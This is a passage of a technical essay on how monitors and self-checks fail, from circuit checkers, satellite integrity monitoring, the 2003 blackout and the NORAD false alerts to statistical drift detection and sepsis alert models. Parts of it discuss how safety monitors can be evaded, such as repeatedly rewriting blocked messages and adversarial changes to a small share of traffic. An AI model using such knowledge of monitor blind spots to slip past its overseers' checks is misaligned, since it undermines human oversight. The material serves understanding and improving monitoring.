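| 0 1 | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 0 |

If either input pair becomes 00 or 11, the output also becomes 00 or 11. Designers can therefore join many of these cells in a tree that reduces any number of pairs to one, which shows whether all of them were valid.

If the gate computing "a AND b" sticks at 0, the first three rows of the table don't change, but the last row gives 00 instead of 10, which exposes the fault. If the gate sticks at 1, f is always 1, and the two middle rows give 11. One stuck gate can change f or g but not both, and turning 10 into 01 would require changing both. The broken checker therefore can't give a valid but incorrect output for a valid input.

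All of this works only if the checker receives the input that exposes the fault. If a and b are never both 1 in ordinary use, the gate stuck at 0 will stay hidden. Suppose a real error then makes the first pair 11 while the second is 10. A sound checker would output 11, but this one outputs 01, and the error goes unreported. *Design of Compact and High Speed Totally Self-Checking CMOS Checkers* (Kavousianos, Nikolos and Sidiropoulos, 1997) states the two assumptions that rule this out: faults occur one at a time, and enough time passes between them for the circuit to receive all the inputs it needs.

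The second assumption can be hard to meet. Kavousianos and colleagues mention an earlier checker for 12-bit words that needed 500 particular pairs of consecutive inputs to expose certain transistor faults. Ozguner (1991) found that the inputs a checker receives in normal operation are sometimes too few to test any tree of two-rail cells, although they can be enough for networks of other shapes. In *Automatic Synthesis of Totally Self-Checking Circuits*, Garvie and Husbands (2019) report that no earlier automatic design method could guarantee a self-testing checker when the circuit it monitored produced a limited range of outputs. They solved this by using a grid of computers to search for suitable circuits.

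The list of faults a checker is designed to handle matters just as much. The classic list contains only wires stuck at 0 or 1, and Smith and Metze say it covers most of the more common failures but not all of them. Omaña, Rossi and Metra, in *High Speed and Highly Testable Parallel Two-Rail Code Checker*, analysed their own design against a longer list that also included transistors stuck on or off, short circuits and brief disturbances. The checker did well on most of these, and two suitable valid inputs were enough to test it. But some of its transistors could fail open without ever changing its response to a valid input, and the failure could stop it from reporting an invalid one. Their remedy is to periodically take the checker out of service and feed it invalid words, an exercise that Anderson and Metze had thought unnecessary.

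### Measurements that should agree

Aircraft receivers check satellite-navigation signals by comparing them with one another. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver estimates its distance from the satellite using the signal's travel time. The receiver's clock isn't accurate enough for this, so the receiver has to solve for its clock error as well as its three position coordinates. Four satellites are enough to find these four unknowns. But with only four, if one distance is badly wrong, the set will usually still fit some position perfectly, and the receiver will report that position.

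A fifth satellite gives the receiver one more measurement than it has unknowns. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses this extra measurement as a check. The receiver finds the position that best fits all five distances, then calculates the difference between each measured distance and the distance this position implies. These differences are normally small. If clock drift makes one satellite's distance 500 metres too long, probably no position will fit all five well, and the receiver raises an alarm once the differences pass a threshold. With a sixth satellite, it can often identify the bad one by leaving out each satellite in turn until the remaining five agree.

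RAIM can also report when it is unable to check positions reliably, which is unusual for a monitor. The errors it can detect depend on how the satellites are spread across the sky. The receiver calculates how large a position error could go undetected, allowing for a small agreed chance of a miss, and compares this with the limit for the current phase of flight. If the possible error exceeds that limit, the receiver alerts the pilot that integrity monitoring is unavailable, even though all the satellites may be working properly.

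The classic form of RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is wrong at a time. If two are wrong, their errors may fit the same false position, and the differences it checks will stay small. An attacker who imitates the whole set of satellites can arrange this deliberately. Newer versions allow for several faults at once, but they require an estimate of how likely such faults are, which a receiver can't work out from the signals it is checking.

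### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people lost power. The blackout began a few minutes after 4 p.m., according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), the interim report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. By then the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had been down for well over an hour and a half.

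According to the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m. Shortly afterwards, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. Its main server failed at 2:41. The system moved the program to a backup server, as designed, but the program was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who did not tell the control room.

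At 3:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. The startup diagnostics confirmed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, so the staff thought they had solved the problem. The alarm program was running, but it was still frozen. The staff learned this at 3:42, when an operator told them that the alarms weren't working. By then three high-voltage lines had touched trees and shut down, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41.

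The task force notes that an alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's had none. FirstEnergy did have automatic pages for failed servers, which worked but came too late and went to the wrong people. A heartbeat from the alarm program might have continued through the stall if a separate routine had sent it, so an end-to-end test would have been safer. For example, the system could have generated a fictitious switch opening every minute and checked that a matching alarm reached the operators' screens. This would probably have exposed the problem about 25 minutes before the first server failed.

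The control room still showed signs of the failure. Paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and nobody seems to have noticed. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had briefly shut down five minutes earlier. The report was correct, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed it as wrong or irrelevant. The broken alarm system had shown no alarm for the line, which made the report less believable.

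NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is fair, since the trees would have gone untrimmed even with a better self-test. But such a test would have given the operators a chance to learn of the 3:05 failure almost an hour before the blackout began.

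### The NORAD false alerts of June 1980

In 1980, false alarms at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, were caused by its heartbeat, a continuous stream of messages that let other command posts tell that their lines to NORAD were open. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

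At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, reports that the count soon jumped to 200. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages had been randomly changing some zeros to 2s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says only that a 46-cent chip "supposedly" caused the alerts.

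The heartbeat could reveal a dead line, but this line was working. The fault occurred before the messages reached it, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. Its own screens received the warning data by another route and never showed the false missiles. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the failure to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

People recognised the error within minutes, using a comparison much like RAIM's. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The comparison worked because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to the command posts, bypassing the faulty chip.

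After the June 3 alert, technicians changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to try to find the faulty part. The false missile warnings returned at 3:38 p.m. The new check failed to stop them, even though it was designed for this error, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD then added programs to compare each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and a display of what the other posts were receiving. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver recalculates. If the results differ, the message was corrupted on the way. The check can't detect corruption that happens before the sender calculates the number, so the comparison with the original data was still necessary.

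The line test also got a new format without missile counts. This made a corrupted test message much less likely to look like an attack, but the test no longer checked the transmission of missile counts, which would matter most in a real warning. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false warnings, but that false warnings continued.

### A correct reading of the wrong quantity

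The self-tests in each of these devices cover a list of faults, even if nobody has written it down, and they can all pass when a fault outside the list occurs. The most awkward of these faults don't involve a broken part. For instance, the valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, so it would have passed any test of whether it showed that command correctly.

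The overflow alarm on the water tank could fail in the same way. Suppose the plant begins to store a liquid 80% as dense as water and nobody adjusts the sensor. A full 10-metre tank now produces the same pressure as 8 metres of water, so the sensor sends 16.8 mA and the display reads 8 metres. If the alarm threshold is 9 metres, the tank will overflow without setting off the alarm. The heartbeat continues and the current stays within its normal range. The yearly proof test also passes, because the technician applies the pressure of 9.5 metres of water and the horn sounds.

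A second pressure sensor would give the same wrong reading as the first. A float on the surface would reveal the mistake, but the plant would need a reason to install one. Filling the tank past 9 metres with the new liquid would also reveal it, but would bring the tank close to the overflow that the alarm is meant to prevent.

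## The statistical assumptions behind monitors, and why their failure can be invisible

Statistical monitors can go out of date in the same way as the tank's display, which was still calibrated for water. Someone measures the hit rate and the false-alarm rate once, on cases with known answers, and people use them to interpret every later alarm.

Applying figures from old cases to new ones requires at least five assumptions. The new cases must behave like the old ones, bad cases must be about as common as before, and the same signs must still mean the same thing. The recorded answers must have been correct. Finally, raising an alarm must not change the outcome that people later use to check it.

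### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose a monitor gives each case a suspicion score, and its designers want it to flag at most 1% of good cases. They score 999 cases that they know are good and set the threshold at the 990th lowest score. A new good case causes a false alarm only if it scores above the threshold, which would put it in the top ten of all 1,000 scores. If the new case is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

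Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to a model's outputs, generalises this argument. The designers choose an acceptable error rate, α, and take n calibration cases with known answers. For each case, they compute a score that is higher the worse the true answer fits the model's prediction. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new case, the method returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. The probability that this set contains the true answer, called its coverage, is at least 1 − α.

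The guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, although a bad model will produce large, uninformative sets. It requires exchangeability, the assumption that the order of past and new cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the new case in with the 999 old ones, nobody should be able to tell from the scores which was new. This assumption fails when the data follow a gradual trend, when a new group of users arrives, or when a person keeps rewriting a blocked message until it gets through.

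The 1% is also an average. Suppose 90% of good cases come from users who write in English, and the monitor flags 0.5% of these. The other 10% come from users who write in other languages, and it flags 5.5% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1%. If the second group grows to half of good cases, the overall rate triples to 3%, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. In the running example, false alarms would rise from 98 to 294 and total alarms from 278 to 474. An operator could easily mistake this for a rise in bad cases.

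*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Companies that test them in California have had to report disengagements, which are interruptions of automated driving. Even accurate counts depend on each company's routes and testing methods as well as its cars, so they can't show whose cars are safer.

A guarantee about false alarms does not limit how many bad cases the monitor misses. To limit those misses, the designers need to calibrate the monitor again on cases they know are bad. With 199 such cases, they could flag everything that scores at least as high as the 20th lowest, and the chance of missing a new bad case would then be at most 20 in 200, or 10%. But this assumes that future bad cases are exchangeable with past ones, which is hard to believe if somebody is trying to get past the monitor.

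### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a change between the data on which people calibrated a monitor and the data it now receives. Let x stand for the information the monitor has about a case and y for the truth, good or bad. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use the standard definitions of two kinds:

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.
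- In label shift, the prevalence changes, but p(x | y) stays the same, so bad cases still look the way bad cases did and good cases the way good ones did.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Label shift also changes p(y | x), because a suspicious case is more likely to be bad when bad cases are more common. So the term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that a different prevalence can't explain.

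A bank's fraud filter might record the amount, place and time of each payment. Covariate shift occurs if more customers travel in summer but a foreign payment is no more likely to be fraud than before. Label shift occurs if the number of frauds doubles and the new ones look just like the old ones. Concept shift occurs if thieves learn to imitate ordinary grocery shopping, so that payments that used to be almost certainly innocent are now sometimes theft.

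People need the prevalence of bad cases to be stable to know how seriously to take an alarm. In the running example, 180 of the 278 alarms are right, or 65%. If the number of bad cases falls from 200 to 20, and the monitor still tells bad cases from good ones as well as before, it will raise about 118 alarms, and only 18 of them, or 15%, will be right.

An operator can detect this change as long as nothing else has changed, because the alarm rate follows a simple formula:

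alarm rate = prevalence × hit rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

In the running example, this is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278. Rearranging the formula gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If the monitor raises 456 alarms in a month instead of 278, the estimated prevalence is (0.0456 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 4%. If it raises only 50, the estimate is about −0.6%, which is a self-alarm. A monitor that flags 1% of good cases should raise about 100 alarms even when there are no bad cases, so at least one of the operator's figures is almost certainly out of date.

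But the 4% estimate is right only if the 456 alarms came from label shift. Covariate shift could also have produced them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the monitor's verdict is the only input. Under covariate shift, 65% of flagged cases are still bad, as are 0.2% of passed ones, and there are simply more flagged cases than before. The two explanations give different results:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
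|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 360 | 295 |
| False alarms | 96 | 161 |
| Misses | 40 | 20 |
| Total bad cases | 400 | 315 |

Garg and colleagues prove a more general version of this, using inputs that follow two overlapping bell curves. Any method that correctly estimates a classifier's error under covariate shift will get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which kind of shift to assume.

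### Twice as many bad cases and the same 278 alarms

Following up the alarms would help to separate the two explanations in the table, because 79% of the alarms are right under label shift and 65% under covariate shift. Some failures are invisible even to an operator who follows up every alarm. Let the number of bad cases in the running example rise from 200 to 400 while the hit rate falls from 90% to 45.5%, and keep the false-alarm rate at 1%:

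| | Flagged before | Flagged after | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 180 | 182 | 20 | 218 |
| Truly good | 98 | 96 | 9,702 | 9,504 |
| Total | 278 | 278 | 9,722 | 9,722 |

The monitor still raises 278 alarms, but it now misses 218 bad cases instead of 20. Staff who check every alarm will find 182 correct instead of 180, a difference much smaller than ordinary random variation.

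A single change can cause this, without two changes happening to cancel out. Suppose that 200 good cases are replaced by 200 bad ones of a new kind that the monitor can't tell from good ones. It will flag 1% of them, as it does with good cases. That adds two hits to the existing 180, so the monitor catches 182 of the 400 bad cases, or 45.5%. This is concept shift, because the monitor receives the same inputs as before but some of them now mean something else. The scores don't change, so looking at their full range instead of the alarm count would not help.

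The alarm rate is one equation with three unknowns. Even an operator who somehow knew that the false-alarm rate was still exactly 1% could conclude only that

hit rate = 0.01 + 0.0178 / prevalence

At a prevalence of 10%, the hit rate would be 18.8%, and the monitor would miss 812 of 1,000 bad cases while still raising 278 alarms. The equation rules out a prevalence below 1.8%, because the hit rate can't exceed 100%. But it sets no useful upper limit on the number of misses, which the operator most needs to know.

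### When two states of the world look the same

If two states of the world produce the same observable data, no calculation on those data can tell them apart, because it would give the same result in both. Adding randomness doesn't help, since a test with an 80% chance of raising an alarm when the monitor is degraded would have the same chance when it is healthy. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because a million cases would only make the estimate of the alarm rate more precise. Statisticians say that the hit rate is not identifiable from such data.

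The limit is less severe if the two states produce slightly different data. A test's chance of raising an alarm can then differ between the states by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any observable event. This distance generally grows as cases accumulate, so tests for shift can eventually detect a small difference, but more cases don't help if the two states produce identically distributed data.

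Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved results of this kind about machine learning. Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data in one setting to make predictions in another, where only unlabelled data is available. In one of their examples, labelled and unlabelled points alternate along a line, like odd and even numbers. The odd points are all labelled 0. The true labels of the even points might be all 0 or all 1, and the learner receives the same data in either case. Any prediction that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one must be 50% or more.

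The example satisfies the covariate shift assumption, because no point has one label in the first setting and a different label in the second. The two sets of points are also very close by a standard measure, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each. Ben-David and colleagues considered three assumptions: that the two sets of inputs are close in this sense, that a single simple rule would work well on both, and that the shift is covariate shift. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for learning to succeed. They proved in 2010 that covariate shift can't replace either of them.

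Real data seldom alternate like this, and neighbouring cases usually have similar labels. But Ben-David and colleagues also point out that when there are far more possible inputs than cases in the sample, the same input will rarely appear in both settings. Any pattern of labels is then compatible with covariate shift. This is probably the normal situation for monitors that read text, since two long messages are hardly ever identical. Many methods assume covariate shift, which the data can't confirm or refute in this situation.

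A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. The paper describes two tasks that give a learner exactly the same data. With enough data, reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to 0% on one task and raises it from 0% to 100% on the other.

These theorems are about training a new predictor. Garg and colleagues extend the problem to estimating the accuracy of an existing one. They show that perfect knowledge of the calibration data and unlimited unlabelled data from the new setting are not enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. That also requires an assumption that leaves only one possible p(y | x) for the new data. If two were possible, some classifier would be more accurate under one than under the other, and the data would not be enough to tell which was true.

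The same paper also offers a method for estimating a model's accuracy on new cases, and it often works. The method sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of calibration cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model is right on 80% of the calibration cases and 80% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 72% of new cases are above 0.7, the method estimates the model's accuracy on them at 72%. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

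The benchmarks included corrupted images and unfamiliar subgroups, which presumably tend to make a model less confident as well as less accurate. It is reasonable to expect this of many everyday shifts, and the impossibility results don't imply that the expectation will usually fail. It does fail for the degraded monitor in the running example, because the monitor's scores haven't changed. The method would estimate its accuracy at 98.8% both before and after the degradation, but its true accuracy fell to 96.9%. The fall is small because most cases are good, even though the number of misses grew elevenfold.

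### When a second monitor helps

The theory in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) applies similar reasoning to the monitors themselves. It describes an evaluator by a partition, which divides all possible inputs into cells of inputs the evaluator can't tell apart. The evaluator must therefore compute the same result for any two inputs in the same cell, whether that result is a verdict or an estimate of its own reliability. In the running example, the 200 new bad cases share cells with good ones.

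Adding a monitor lets a group of monitors distinguish more cases only if the new one separates at least one pair of inputs that none of the existing monitors separates. Suppose one fraud filter records only whether a payment is large or small, and another records only whether it is domestic or foreign. Together they distinguish four kinds of payment. A third filter that flags large foreign payments adds no new distinction, because the first two already separate those payments from the rest. A filter that checks whether the customer's phone is near the shop could split each of the four groups in two, and might catch the thieves who imitate grocery shopping.

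A monitor can't find its own blind spots by examining cases one at a time, because two cases it can't tell apart always produce the same self-report. Mahran notes that this limit doesn't apply when both cases are presented together, since the pair is a third input. A model that passes a good message and a bad one separately might therefore still detect the difference when it compares them, but someone would first have to pick the right pair. A pass from an evaluator that is too coarse for the task also looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one.

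The theory is better at showing which monitors can't fix a blind spot than at showing which ones will, because a monitor that can separate two cases may still judge them wrongly. Mahran gives the example of a system that can copy its input. By the theory's definition, it distinguishes every input from every other, but it may still be incompetent at judging them. The theory also treats separation as all or nothing, whereas real monitors produce noisy scores. A second monitor with the same blind spots as the first could therefore still catch some of its random errors, depending on how independent the two monitors' errors are. Finding out which cases a monitor confuses also requires an evaluator that can tell those cases apart.

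### Calibration labels that were wrong from the start

A monitor's measured hit rate depends on the accuracy of the labels used to calculate it. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 calibration cases are bad, but the reviewers recognise only 200 of them. If the monitor flags 180 of the 200 cases labelled bad and none of the 100 that the reviewers overlooked, its measured hit rate is 90%, but its true hit rate is 180 out of 300, or 60%. The operator sees nothing wrong, and asking the same reviewers to repeat the check would probably give 90% again.

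Random labelling mistakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose a monitor catches 180 of 200 bad cases, or 90%. The reviewers recognise all 200 but also mislabel 98 of the 9,800 good cases (1%) as bad, and the monitor flags only about one of those 98. Its measured hit rate is then 181 out of 298, or 61%.

A hospital warning system shows how much the choice of labels can matter in practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, the American medical software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.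 Their totals imply these counts:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group whom an alert would have helped most. Its AUC was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%.

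Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognised the condition. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition of sepsis. Epic's figure may have been correct under its own definition but of little use to a hospital.

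The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

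The study did not measure accuracy, and the alert counts have more than one possible explanation. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the alerts may have been as accurate as before. Or the model may have become less accurate because patients with COVID-19 differed from those in its training data. Michigan could pause the alerts without knowing which explanation was right, because the alerts were overburdening nurses either way.

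*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of Epic's original sepsis model in different places gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92.

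This was a clear improvement, but results still varied between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could have caught a very different share of cases. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

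### Alarms that change the outcome

In the 2026 test, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a clinician to place those orders, and the patient could then count as a correct prediction, making the model look more accurate than it was. It is somewhat reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, and that this version replaced an existing alert. But the researchers acknowledge that changes in clinicians' behaviour are a widely recognised problem with "no standard solution".

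Alarms can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because people prevent what it predicted. In the running example, suppose a bad case is a patient who will deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 278 flagged patients, and the treatment works for 80% of the 180 who need it, preventing 144 bad outcomes. The hospital will then record 36 bad outcomes among flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The hit rate calculated from these records is 36 out of 56, or 64%, although the true rate is 90%. The share of alarms that were right appears to be 13% (36 of 278), although it is actually 65%. If the treatment always worked, the measured hit rate would be zero.

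*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports large errors of this kind in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured hit rate was off by about 40% of its true value and the measured share of correct alarms by about 65%, even though the monitor had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a monitor that was saving lives.

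*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. In its hypothetical example, a model estimates that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients go without it and die, which makes the prediction look right. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%. By then, better machines might have saved some of them, but the records would not show this because none of them received ECMO.

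Checking the monitor only on people who received no treatment doesn't solve this problem, because clinicians mostly treat patients who seem to be at high risk, so the untreated ones mostly have low scores. In the running example, the untreated group would contain 20 bad outcomes and no alarms. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that standard measures such as accuracy and AUC are biased after deployment unless the calculation accounts for who was likely to get treatment.

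Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that researchers can still use untreated patients to detect a change in the monitor if they check whether patients with a given predicted risk deteriorate as often as before, rather than estimating the hit rate. This works under either of two conditions. The first, which Feng and colleagues call conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom clinicians treat would have fared the same without treatment as those whom they don't. This is a different assumption from the exchangeability of past and new cases. The second is that any bias from clinicians selecting patients using information the researchers lack stays constant over time, so that it cancels out when researchers compare two periods. The second condition seems doubtful in a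 hospital where clinicians are gradually learning how far to trust the monitor.

Ansari and colleagues instead add the prevented outcomes back in. In the running example, the records show 56 bad outcomes and the alarms prevented 144, which makes 200. The monitor failed to flag 20 of these, so its hit rate is 1 − 20/200, or 90%. Of its 278 alarms, 36 + 144 = 180 were right, or 65%. Nobody can observe the 144 prevented outcomes, so researchers have to estimate that number from how well the treatment works. The estimate assumes that they have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients, an assumption that Ansari and colleagues acknowledge is untestable.

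Without that estimate, the same records could come from two different hospitals. In the first, the monitor correctly flags 180 of 200 patients in danger, and treatment saves 144 of them. In the second, the monitor correctly flags only 36 of 56, and treatment does nothing. Both hospitals record 278 alarms, 36 bad outcomes among flagged patients and 20 among the rest. A hospital could find out which case applies by hiding the alarm from staff for a random selection of patients. About 65% of the patients whose alarms were hidden would deteriorate in the first hospital, compared with 13% in the second. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding alarms ethically troubling once clinicians rely on them, since the patients without them may be harmed.

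## Tests that detect a change in the data

Comparing new cases with the ones used for calibration requires no new labels, so a program can do it every day. If the two sets differ, the old hit rate and false-alarm rate may no longer apply, and somebody should check them.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%, the test reports a shift.

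In the running example, the simplest test uses only the number of alarms. If nothing has changed, a monitor that averages 278 alarms per 10,000 cases will raise between about 246 and 310 in 95% of months, so a count outside that range is evidence of a shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses all the scores. At every possible score, it compares the shares of old and new cases that fall below that score, then takes the largest gap. Suppose the largest gap is 15 percentage points, at a score of 0.3, with 60% of old cases and 45% of new ones below it. At the 5% level, the test would report a shift if each sample had 1,000 cases, where a gap of about 6 points is enough, but not if each had 100, where the gap must be about 19 points.

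Images and messages have thousands of features, and comparing all the features at once works badly. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) proved in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that two popular families of tests become less likely to detect a real difference between two sources as the number of features grows, even if the difference stays equally large. The usual remedy is to reduce each case to a few numbers before testing.

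Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many ways of detecting a change in the data. They took two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and altered the test images. Some changes added noise or rotated the images, some removed many of the zeros, and some were adversarial (designed to fool the classifier). The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the tests used between 10 and 10,000 images.

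The best method overall used the image classifier that was already there. For each image, the classifier gives ten probabilities, one for each kind of image it knows. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares old and new values of each probability. Ten tests have ten chances of a false alarm, so each one uses a level of 0.5% instead of 5%. The method detected these shares of the simulated shifts:

| | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
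|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large shifts | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Small shifts | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Shifts affecting 10% of images | 25% | 54% | 66% |

The last row is discouraging for safety monitors because someone trying to get a few messages past a filter has no reason to alter 10% of the traffic. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and found that adversarial changes were the hardest single type to detect when they affected only a small share of the images.

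Reducing each case to ten numbers can also hide a shift completely, because very different images can produce the same ten probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely unless someone is attacking the system.

### Harmless changes that set off the test

The same experiments also produced unnecessary alarms. In one, the researchers took photographs of 100 objects seen from all sides and used the views from one half of the circle as the old data and those from the other half as the new data. The test correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also reported a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. Researchers had assumed that the two sets were random samples from the same source.

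In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their test detected the shift in the data during the first wave, after a delay, while the diagnostic model's average AUC stayed roughly constant. The shift could still have been harmful, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them. In simulated shifts, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

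Sample size mattered here too. When the researchers gradually raised the proportion of men, a test on 4,000 X-rays detected the change once the increase reached 40%, but a test on 500 never did. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of harmful and harmless shifts in *When to Trust a PFN*. They ran 15 existing detectors on seven shifts that clearly reduced a model's accuracy and seven that didn't. In one harmless shift, in data on adult incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm every time. Several of the detectors that did best on the harmful shifts also raised alarms on most of the harmless ones, so they did well partly because they raised alarms at almost any shift.

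Nguyen and colleagues explain why such a detector can't track harm perfectly. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, a shift changes a model's accuracy only by changing how many cases fall where the model is wrong, but the detector responds to movement anywhere. In the running example, suppose 3,000 good cases from one group of users replace 3,000 from another, and the monitor judges both groups correctly. Many tests would report a shift, though the monitor has made no new mistakes. If instead only 200 cases move to where the monitor misses them, its misses rise elevenfold, though 98% of the data look the same as before.

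The inputs to language models change all the time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts differ significantly over time, between groups of users and between regions. A monitor that tested for any change would probably raise so many alarms that people would stop reading them. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, therefore combines a general test with separate checks on the kinds of content most likely to cause harm.

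### Testing by betting

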